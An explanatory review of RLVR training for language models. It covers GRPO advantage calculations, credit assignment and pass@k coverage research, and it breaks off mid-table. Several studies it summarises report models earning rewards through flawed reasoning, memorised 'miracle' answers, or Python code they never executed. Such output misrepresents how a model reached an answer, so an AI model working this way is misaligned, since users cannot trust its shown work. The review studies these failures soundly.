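Lambert and colleagues introduced RLVR in November 2024, calling it a novel method but also a simplified form of existing approaches. Others had already trained models by rewarding matching math answers and by using feedback from running code. Tülu 3 extended the method to several skills and made it the last stage of a general-purpose training recipe, after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. In the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, this stage raised the MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3%.

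DeepSeek-R1 followed two months later with a much longer training run and much larger gains. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who thought almost all 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

The computing budgets have grown since then. In December 2026, Lambert compared the GPU-hours that three models spent on pre-training and on reinforcement learning:

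| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

The Beam figures follow from the number of GPUs and the weeks they ran. For Inkling 2 Small, the developer Thinking Machines gave the length of pre-training but not the number of GPUs, so Lambert estimated that number. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because much of its time goes into sampling answers, and GPUs perform fewer calculations per hour when sampling than in pre-training.

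Lambert also reproduces a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers Anthropic and OpenAI together. In the chart, pre-training falls from 67% of their combined computing at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates. Neither comparison separates verifiable rewards from other kinds, so both show the growth of reinforcement learning as a whole.

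### The signals that remain

Outcome rewards from verifiers dominate the training of reasoning, but finished models also depend on imitation and human preferences. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards and a reward for staying in one language.
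3. It fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct answers sampled from the model, and about 200,000 other examples, including writing, translation and factual questions.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a mixture of reasoning and general requests, and brought in the preference rewards near the end.

R1-Zero, which was trained with only the rule-based rewards, nearly matched the finished R1 on AIME, scoring 77.9% against 79.8%. It was much worse as an assistant. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, it scored 46.6% against R1's 83.3%. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares replies to general requests, its win rate was 24.7% against R1's 87.6%. After only the first round of fine-tuning, the model scored 71.7% on IFEval but solved only 59.0% of the AIME problems. Later stages recovered the lost math performance.

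R1's style also came largely from imitation. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid personal pronouns. For R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite samples of reasoning in a more natural style, then used the rewrites as examples for producing more in the first person, which users found more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this voice results from its design choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. For safety, DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

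NVIDIA's 2026 reports show how the company now combines these signals. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes RLVR across many tasks as the main reinforcement learning stage. The separate software stage comes next, followed by RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interactions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists safety and chat alongside math, code, search and office work in a single RLVR stage.

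*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage after supervised fine-tuning that combines RLVR and RLHF. The software sends each answer to the verifier or reward model for its task. NVIDIA then uses the resulting model as the starting point for specialised teacher models.

Developers have also returned to some tasks that DeepSeek left out. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with either verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to mathematical proofs, with a language model as the judge. The judge makes it possible to train on proofs, but it is the kind of learned grader that DeepSeek had avoided for reasoning tasks. The training set contains 9,597 problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra could prove in one to three out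 of four attempts, as judged by another model.

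## How one score changes the whole answer

A grader gives each answer one number, and the training algorithm uses that number to update billions of parameters. GRPO, the most common method for training reasoning models, compares each answer's score with the average score for answers to the same question. If the score is above average, training makes every token in the answer more likely, including the tokens in any faulty steps. Whether the model keeps making those faulty steps depends largely on how often they lead to wrong answers elsewhere.

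### The objective and the update

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to maximise

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and E[R(x, y)] is the average reward over the prompts and the model's sampled answers. The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the model with a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the model's answers, so an answer that has become twice as likely contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty counts, and some developers set it to zero.

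A checker that returns 0 or 1 gives no hint of how a small change in the parameters would affect the reward. Policy gradient methods get around this with an identity:

∇E[R] = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)].

The left side is the direction of parameter change that raises the average reward. The right side needs only sampled answers, their scores and the model's own probabilities, so any program can serve as the checker. In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert splits the update into the direction that makes the sampled text more likely and a number for how good the text was. The parameters move in that direction if the number is positive and the opposite way if it is negative.

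In practice that number is the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. PPO, which much early RLHF used, estimates the expected reward with a second large model trained alongside the language model. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids training a second model by sampling a group of answers to each question and using their average score as the estimate.

### Eight answers to one question

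For an answer i with reward r_i, GRPO calculates

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

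| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare outcome gets a larger push than each of the common ones, whether it is a correct answer to a hard question or a mistake on an easy one. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

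Such groups are common when a model almost never or almost always solves a question. If it succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight answers will contain no correct answer, and if it succeeds 99% of the time, the same share will contain no wrong one. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all correct or all wrong. Developers therefore often filter their questions. For *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues at NVIDIA removed every prompt that the starting model always or never solved.

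Dividing by the standard deviation also gives hard and easy questions more weight. With one correct answer in eight, the positive advantages add up to 2.65, compared with 4 when half the answers are correct. Without the division, the totals would be 0.875 and 2, a wider relative gap.

### One advantage for every token

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. GRPO multiplies each term by the same advantage. Leaving out the KL penalty, it maximises the average, over all answers i and tokens t, of

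min(ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i).

The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much training on one batch of answers can change the model. If ε is 0.2, a token in a correct answer no longer contributes to the update once it is 20% more likely than when the model sampled it. The advantage A_i has no token index because it is the same for every token in the answer.

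The credit assignment problem is to work out which parts of an answer earned its score, and GRPO does not address it within a single answer. In the earlier example, ten of sixteen answers to the question about primes below 20 ended in 77. Each of the ten has an advantage of +0.77, and each of the six wrong answers has −1.29. One of the ten reached 77 by counting 9 as a prime and leaving out 2 and 7, and training reinforces that list as strongly as the correct ones. Three of the wrong answers left out only 2 and had the other seven primes right, but training makes all of their tokens less likely.

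If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit at most, when p is 50%, and it falls to 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. In supervised fine-tuning, a written solution of 300 tokens gives the model 300 targets. Many of those tokens are easy to predict and so teach little, but each target applies to a definite place in the text.

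Qian and colleagues measured how well the final score reflects the reasoning before it. They took math answers from two 30-billion-parameter models, kept the first 90% of the reasoning and had the model finish it again several times. For short, correct answers to hard problems, only 74% of the new endings were correct, even though the original reasoning had earned full reward. The checker was almost perfect on these problems, so checking errors can't explain the difference. Many wrong answers also contained reasoning from which the model could still reach the right result. Both mismatches between score and reasoning were larger for shorter answers, which is a problem for developers who give extra reward for brevity.

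Qian and colleagues then replaced each answer's score with the average score of eight such retries. With this change, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano reached 95.4% on the 2026 AIME problems, compared with 91.5% with ordinary GRPO. The Qwen model improved only from 89.0% to 90.0%. They picked the best version from each run by its test scores, which inflates the results for both methods, but Nemotron's larger gain suggests that poor credit assignment can reduce a model's accuracy.

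### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Uesato and colleagues found faulty steps behind many correct answers in 2022, and newer models have the same problem. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers from three Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B, acting as judge, found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of those answers. The models gave these answers before any further reinforcement learning, so that training would have started by rewarding a lot of bad reasoning.

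Mang, Chen and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 9,000 math problems with an outcome reward (*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, 2025). Given 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the trained model reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of them. When the reasoning also had to be sound, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure fell to 26.7%.

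Human annotators sorted the faulty solutions into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Many teachers would forgive that, but the 21 "Miracle Steps" were more serious. The correct result appeared without any derivation, after working that had made no progress towards it.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer. They made it reply without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems where its solution had contained Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those where the solution had other faults. This is consistent with the model having memorised some answers in pre-training, but the evidence is only a correlation. If the model does jump to a remembered answer, an outcome reward reinforces both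 the jump and the irrelevant working before it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the rewards themselves in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each question from GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval several times. Programs checked the final answers, and human raters assessed the steps with help from arithmetic and code checkers. The solutions fell into four groups: sound reasoning with a correct answer, sound reasoning with a wrong answer ("near misses"), flawed reasoning with a correct answer ("lucky guesses"), and flawed reasoning with a wrong answer.

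Lucky guesses received rewards close to those of sound, correct solutions, and near misses scored about as badly as solutions that were wrong throughout. This is true by definition for the outcome reward, but two trained step graders showed a similar pattern. Their scores followed the correctness of the answer much more closely than the quality of the steps.

Wang and colleagues then added a reward for each stretch of reasoning. This reward was higher when small random changes to the model's internal state at the end of the stretch had little effect on its predicted answer. On six math tests, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 68.6% before training, 69.6% after ordinary GRPO and 71.8% after GRPO with the extra reward. The tests scored final answers, so these results don't establish that the model made fewer lucky guesses.

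### Two tasks where the method can be checked

Alam and Rastogi (2025) chose two tasks with exactly one best solution for *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* because free-form reasoning is difficult to judge. In activity scheduling, the model receives a table of start and end times and must pick the largest set of activities that don't overlap. A simple method that always works is to sort the activities by end time, then go down the list and take each one that fits. In the other task, the model must find the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest series of rising values that keeps the original order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606.

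The model had to list the chosen items and say how many there were. A model can guess a count, such as 3, but is much less likely to guess the items. Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 problems per task, with 5 to 16 rows each, and tested on lengths not used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 updates, using eight answers per question and no KL penalty. In one version the reward depended only on the count, and in another it required the complete list to be right. The results below use the most common response among 256 samples.

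| Task | Training | Correct number | Correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | None | 24% | 0.4% |
| Scheduling | Reward for the number | 68% | 34% |
| Scheduling | Reward for the exact list | 74% | 72% |
| Increasing subsequence | Reward for the number | 58% | 8% |
| Increasing subsequence | Reward for the exact list | 63% | 42% |

On the scheduling task, rewarding the number also made the lists much better, so the model had learned more than how to guess. On the subsequence task, the same kind of reward improved the number but not the lists. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only brief answers. A small bonus for showing its work kept the responses long, but nearly all of them contained Python code that the model never worked through to reach its answer.

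Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict the model's numbers from simple features of the input, such as its length and how often the values rose. These features explained none of the variation in the model's numbers before training, and 74% after training on the number alone. Alam and Rastogi take this as a sign of superficial heuristics. However, the features included good approximations to the correct answer, so a model that really solved the problems would also become more predictable. The gap between correct numbers and correct lists is stronger evidence of superficial heuristics.

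The scheduling model also can't usually have been following the standard method as it wrote it out. Its answers often began with a list supposedly sorted by end time, but even after training on exact lists, the order was fully correct in only about 2% of answers. Rewarding only the sorting step led the model to submit the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The experiment used small problems and mainly one model, though Llama-3.1-8B showed similar trends when trained on the number. Rewarding the exact list was still an outcome reward, since it ignored the working. This reward did better on both tasks, probably because a whole list is harder to get right by luck.

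### When training weeds out bad steps

A mistake that leads to a correct result once may lead to wrong results more often elsewhere. Four of the sixteen answers about primes left out 2. One was the lucky answer, with an advantage of +0.77, and the other three had −1.29 each, so the total for the omission was about −3.1. Only the lucky answer counted 9 as a prime, so the total for that mistake was +0.77. But if the next question is to find the sum of the primes below 12, counting 9 gives 37 instead of 28.

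Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. For a given question, let p be the share of answers with sound reasoning, s the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, and u the same chance for unsound reasoning. In large groups, with σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

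- (1 − p)(s − u) / σ for sound reasoning
- −p(s − u) / σ for unsound reasoning.

If sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning (s > u), training favours it on average. Suppose 20% of answers use sound reasoning (p = 0.2), with s = 0.9 and u = 0.1. The average advantage is then +1.46 for sound answers and −0.36 for unsound ones. An unsound answer that happens to be correct still gets +1.69, but nine out of ten unsound answers are wrong and get −0.59.

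The theorem covers whole solutions to training questions, so it doesn't guarantee that every bad step disappears or that the improvement carries over to new problems. The pressure can also vanish in several situations:

- **Guessing works.** If the answer is a small number or the model has memorised it, u may be nearly as high as s.
- **The model has no sound solution to prefer.** When p is zero, lucky guesses still get positive advantages, and the only competition comes from other unsound answers.
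- **Every answer is correct.** The advantages are then zero, however poor the reasoning. In a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model got nearly all answers to the easier questions right after 180 steps, but a substantial share still contained flawed reasoning.
- **The same mistake keeps passing.** As Zhang points out, a wrong program that gets past a weak set of tests will do so every time.

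Rewarding only final answers can teach a model a sound method. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle with two separate chains of points. Given a starting point, the model has to name the end of its chain. It could move back and forth along the way and still earn the reward, but the paper proves that a simplified one-layer model learns to move straight along the chain. The proof requires that the model start with a slight preference for moving forward and that the training data include enough short problems.

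Without short problems, training barely changes this model for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. An untrained model that starts far from the end will probably jump between the chains on the way, so its chance of success is close to 50% whatever its first step was. In a short problem, the model starts near the end, where a single good step can decide the reward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve systems of equations. On problems of difficulty 15, it scored 52.9% after training on that difficulty alone and 96.2% after training on a mixture from 1 to 15. It still scored 91.6% after training only on difficulties 1 to 10. In a version where each value depended on the one before, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the expected method step by step.

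The evidence is less clear on ordinary math problems. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and counted a solution only if its answer was correct and a smaller model judged its reasoning sound. The trained version did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training cutoff, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result on those. However, the trained version did no better on Minerva, a test with many physics problems, and its advantage was smaller on easier math.

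In one training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. Ding and colleagues found no such rise when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model. Its accuracy improved, but about 30% of its correct answers still had flawed reasoning throughout training. The model may still have produced many more sound solutions. For example, if accuracy rose from 20% to 60% while the flawed share of correct answers stayed at 30%, sound solutions would increase from 14 to 42 per 100 attempts, and correct answers with flawed reasoning would increase from 6 to 18.

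Results from smaller models are more discouraging. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that RLVR made the steps in GSM8K solutions more consistent with one another, but cautions that consistent steps can still be wrong. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, outcome rewards raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy from 33% to 54%, while the share of valid solutions, measured on only 45 questions, fell from 56% to 40%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of a 1-billion-parameter model at thirteen points in training. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose by 3.3 percentage points, but its internal response to an inserted arithmetic error did not change.

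Ding and colleagues also tried treating flawed solutions as wrong, even when the answer was correct. Their model improved more slowly at first but ended with a better AIME score than under the ordinary outcome reward. Rewarding correct answers from flawed solutions helped early in training, when the model could produce few fully sound solutions, but held it back later.

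## How training shifts a model among the strategies it already has

Outcome rewards act on answers that the model produces, so they can't reinforce a method that never appears in those answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new abilities or makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues found that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when both get enough attempts, while work on longer training found that it widened the range of problems a model can solve. Both findings can be true, because training helps on some problems and hurts on others, and the balance differs between tests.

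### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on math, coding and visual problems. For math, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models. Most of the trained versions came from another team, which had trained them on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up with and then overtook them on every math benchmark. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The coding and visual benchmarks showed the same pattern. Lucky guesses can't explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

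Most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) came from problems that the base model could already solve some of the time. After training a 7-billion-parameter model, fewer Minerva problems had success rates of 10% or 20%, and more had rates near 100%, but the model also never solved more of the problems than before. In a run on 2,000 competition problems, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell as training went on. With all six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

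The researchers also checked whether the trained model's reasoning was new. They calculated how probable each token in its answers to two AIME problems was under the base model. On average, these answers were about as probable as the base model's most typical ones, which suggests that the base model could have written them. However, two problems are a small sample, and an average over a long answer can hide a few improbable steps on which the solution depends.

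Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's answers more alike, which could narrow its coverage. To test this, Yue and colleagues sampled the trained model more randomly, until its output varied as much as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap. However, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well ahead of its base model even with many attempts. Imitation can bring in methods from a stronger model, which a check of the final answer can't supply.

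### Why longer training can give the opposite result

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt, so its pass@1 is 2%. The chance that 256 attempts at a problem all fail is 0.98^256, or 0.6%, so its pass@256 is 99%. After training, the model's chance per attempt rises to 60% on 70% of the problems and falls to zero on the rest. Its pass@1 is now 42% (0.7 × 0.6) and its pass@256 is 70%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model solves more of the problems when each one gets more than about 60 attempts.

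Training can also widen coverage when the base model almost never succeeds. If it solves each problem 0.01% of the time, its pass@256 is only 2.5%. Training that raises the success rate to 5% brings pass@256 to nearly 100%, even though the base model could already solve every problem.

Liu and colleagues reported wider coverage after prolonged training in *ProRL* (2025). Cheng, Huang and colleagues revisited the dispute in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) and agreed with Liu and colleagues that large gains generally appear where the base model's coverage is low. In earlier experiments by Wen and colleagues, the trained model also did better than the base model on AIME at up to 1,024 attempts, but they counted only solutions with sound reasoning.

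NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how to keep a long training run going. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, using about 16,000 GPU-hours and 136,000 tasks in math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The main obstacle was a loss of variety in the model's answers, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. NVIDIA loosened the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, and skipped questions that the model always or never solved. It also kept a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. This penalty began to dominate the updates as the model changed, so NVIDIA periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model.

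NVIDIA's training improved single-attempt scores (pass@1) by 14.7% on math, 13.9% on code and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These figures don't measure coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. The training method may be one reason why NVIDIA's results differ from those of Yue and colleagues. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty ten times as strong as NVIDIA's, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 improved coverage slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models had many attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change that.

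### Rewards for behaviour that a model rarely shows

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) controlled the starting point in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained four Qwen models to produce one exact film quotation. They rewarded an output only if it contained the whole quotation, and used a length penalty to discourage rambling. They measured each model's success rate on 10,000 samples.

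| Model | Before training | After training with the pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A model that succeeds 3.52% of the time has a 25% chance of earning at least one reward in a group of eight samples, while a model that succeeds 0.48% of the time has only a 4% chance. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never produced the quotation, so there was nothing to reward. Clay and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of it until it produced the quotation 42.8% of the time, and training with the same reward raised that to 100%. This shows that the model could learn the quotation and that the base model failed because its starting probability was too low. Clay and colleagues also describe Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but its success rate rose about twentyfold, so it may have been learning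 slowly.

They next gave partial credit according to edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the quotation. This outcome reward is dense, meaning it can rank two failed attempts. Qwen3-1.7B now reached nearly 50%. But a near miss received almost as much reward as a perfect match, and a copy fine-tuned on the quotation ended up producing exact matches less often than under the pass-or-fail reward.

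Clay and colleagues repeated the comparison on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The dense reward was a process reward, in which a language model judge gave credit for five intermediate results in the solution.

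Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training. The pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2%, and the process reward to 92.2%. Some of the trained model's solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

Clay and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards, which are zero for almost every attempt, cause the limits that others attribute to reinforcement learning. Their results support this for rare behaviour but not for behaviour the model never shows. At a success rate of 0.48%, the base model would produce the quotation at least once in about 71% of sets of 256 attempts, so the quotation was usually within its coverage as Yue and colleagues measure it (pass@256). Clay and colleagues also trained a copy of the math model to avoid the right answer, 117, until that answer appeared in none of 128 samples. With the process reward, this copy earned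 more partial credit but still never reached 117.

The judge in the experiment also had a known solution, and the model was tested on the problem it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that the method works on other problems. It also doesn't establish a success rate above which training works, since a pass-or-fail reward was enough when the model started at 3.5% on the quotation but stalled when it started at 3.9% on the math problem.

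### A worst-case limit

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse this barrier mathematically in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. In their setting, an answer has N tokens, each with k possible values, and only one sequence is correct. A base model that produces that sequence with probability α needs about 1/α attempts to find it once. With k = 10 and N = 20, random guessing has α = 10⁻²⁰ and needs about 10²⁰ attempts.

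A process reward that checks each token as the model writes it makes the search much easier. The model needs about 10 guesses to find the first token, another 10 to find the second, and about 200 in total. The number of guesses grows in proportion to the length of the answer, whereas under an outcome reward it can grow exponentially.

For questions on which the base model has at least probability α, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that training can reach an error rate of ε with a number of graded answers of about

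(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The margin γ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate the right next token from the wrong ones.

For a set of questions, the number of graded answers that training needs depends on how the base model's chances of answering correctly vary across the set. Suppose the model has at least a 1% chance (α = 0.01) on 95% of the questions and is only guessing on the other 5%. Training can bring the error rate close to 5% with a number of graded answers that depends on 1/α = 100. Going well below 5% means solving questions that the model can only guess at, and the number of graded answers can then be exponential in N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that for some tasks no algorithm that learns only from outcome rewards can avoid needing that many.

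They also trained a small artificial model on answers of 128 tokens. For 4 of 32 kinds of question, the base model's probability of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. After 4,000 updates with outcome rewards, these probabilities were still near zero, while process rewards raised their average.

The theorem assumes a linear model whose features stay fixed, a clear margin for every correct token and exactly one correct answer per question. Real models can change their features, and a math problem usually has many acceptable solutions whose probabilities add up. The theorem also describes the worst case. In experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues, for example, models trained on short problems learned a method that also worked on longer ones. The proof makes it plausible that outcome rewards fail on questions far beyond the base model's ability, but it doesn't show how many real questions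 are that difficult for it.

### Why random rewards can raise math scores

If training mostly strengthens existing behaviour, even a meaningless reward might sometimes help. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards improved the math scores of some Qwen models. Clay and colleagues examined when this happens by giving every answer a random score between 0 and 1 and varying the prompts.

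Training on 100 math prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on two math tests, while training on 10,000 general chat prompts barely improved one score and lowered the other. After about 400 steps on 100 math prompts, the fine-tuned version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 86% to about 32% on the math test GSM8K, but its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores fell sharply.

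According to Clay and colleagues, this happens because a model gives its usual answers most often, so those answers collect the most rewards by chance. Repeated training on a few prompts makes the model more likely to write what it already tends to write. This helps if those tendencies are good, as they seem to be for Qwen in mathematics, and hurts if they are not. When training covers a broad set of prompts, random rewards instead reinforce arbitrary responses, and the model's output becomes less predictable.

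This explanation is incomplete. The model's usual answers also get the most low scores by chance, so something in the update, perhaps the clipping, must favour the high scores. The two sets of prompts differed in size and subject as well as breadth. Even so, a higher math score after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. A run with random rewards is a useful control, particularly for Qwen models.

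### Fewer strategies per question

Cheng and colleagues examined the methods used in the models' answers. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on the same 48,000 math problems. Both runs used GRPO for 200 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 512 questions per step.

For Qwen, they then sampled 16 answers to each of 240 math, science and coding questions before training, and another 16 after it. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one, without being shown which answers came from the trained version. A second language model checked the labels. Simplifying an equation and searching through every case counted as different strategies, but answers that differed only in notation or arithmetic mistakes counted as the same one.

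The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. One coding question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Before training, eight of the model's 16 answers used a fast search through a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used the fast search. The model had trained only on mathematics, so training also changed its choice of strategy in a subject the reward didn't cover.

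Of the trained model's answers, 12.7% used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In another coding task, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used a faster search. These strategies may not be new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time. A second batch of base answers would probably also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% figure isn't adjusted for this.

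### Coverage falls on most math tests and rises on a planning task

Cheng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers to each question on several tests. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model has to move coloured boxes to their targets.

| Test | Model | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@1024 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| MATH500 | Gemma | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
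| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Gemma | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

On the math tests, pass@1 always rose and coverage fell in five of the six comparisons. The AIME changes are weak evidence because each year has only 30 problems. Qwen's coverage fell on the 2024 problems because it no longer solved two questions after training, one it had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and another it had solved once. Its coverage rose on the 2025 problems because it solved two questions it had not solved before, one 24 times and the other once. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

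The BoxNet results are firmer. Gemma solved 14 more of the 100 problems, including one that went from no correct answers in 1,024 attempts to 749. But it became less reliable on the 16 problems it could already solve, giving 2,819 fewer correct answers on those and 1,011 more on the additional 14. Its single-attempt accuracy therefore fell, even though its coverage nearly doubled.

Training can also remove a method that used to work well. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the math problems plus 5,000 coding problems. On the programming test CodeContests, its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but its coverage fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. It stopped solving 22 problems and started solving 12 new ones. One of the 22 asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model had solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case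 by sorting the list first. Every program the trained model wrote for this problem was too slow.

### A model of strategy choice

To explain these mixed results, Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model in which answering has two stages. The language model first chooses a strategy z for a question x, and then writes an answer y using that strategy:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) π(y | x, z).

Suppose the base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. In training, A and B lead to correct answers and C does not. Training removes C and divides its share between A and B in proportion to their original probabilities. A's probability rises to 50/80, or 62.5%, and B's to 30/80, or 37.5%.

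| Strategy that a related task needs | Chance of choosing it before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% |
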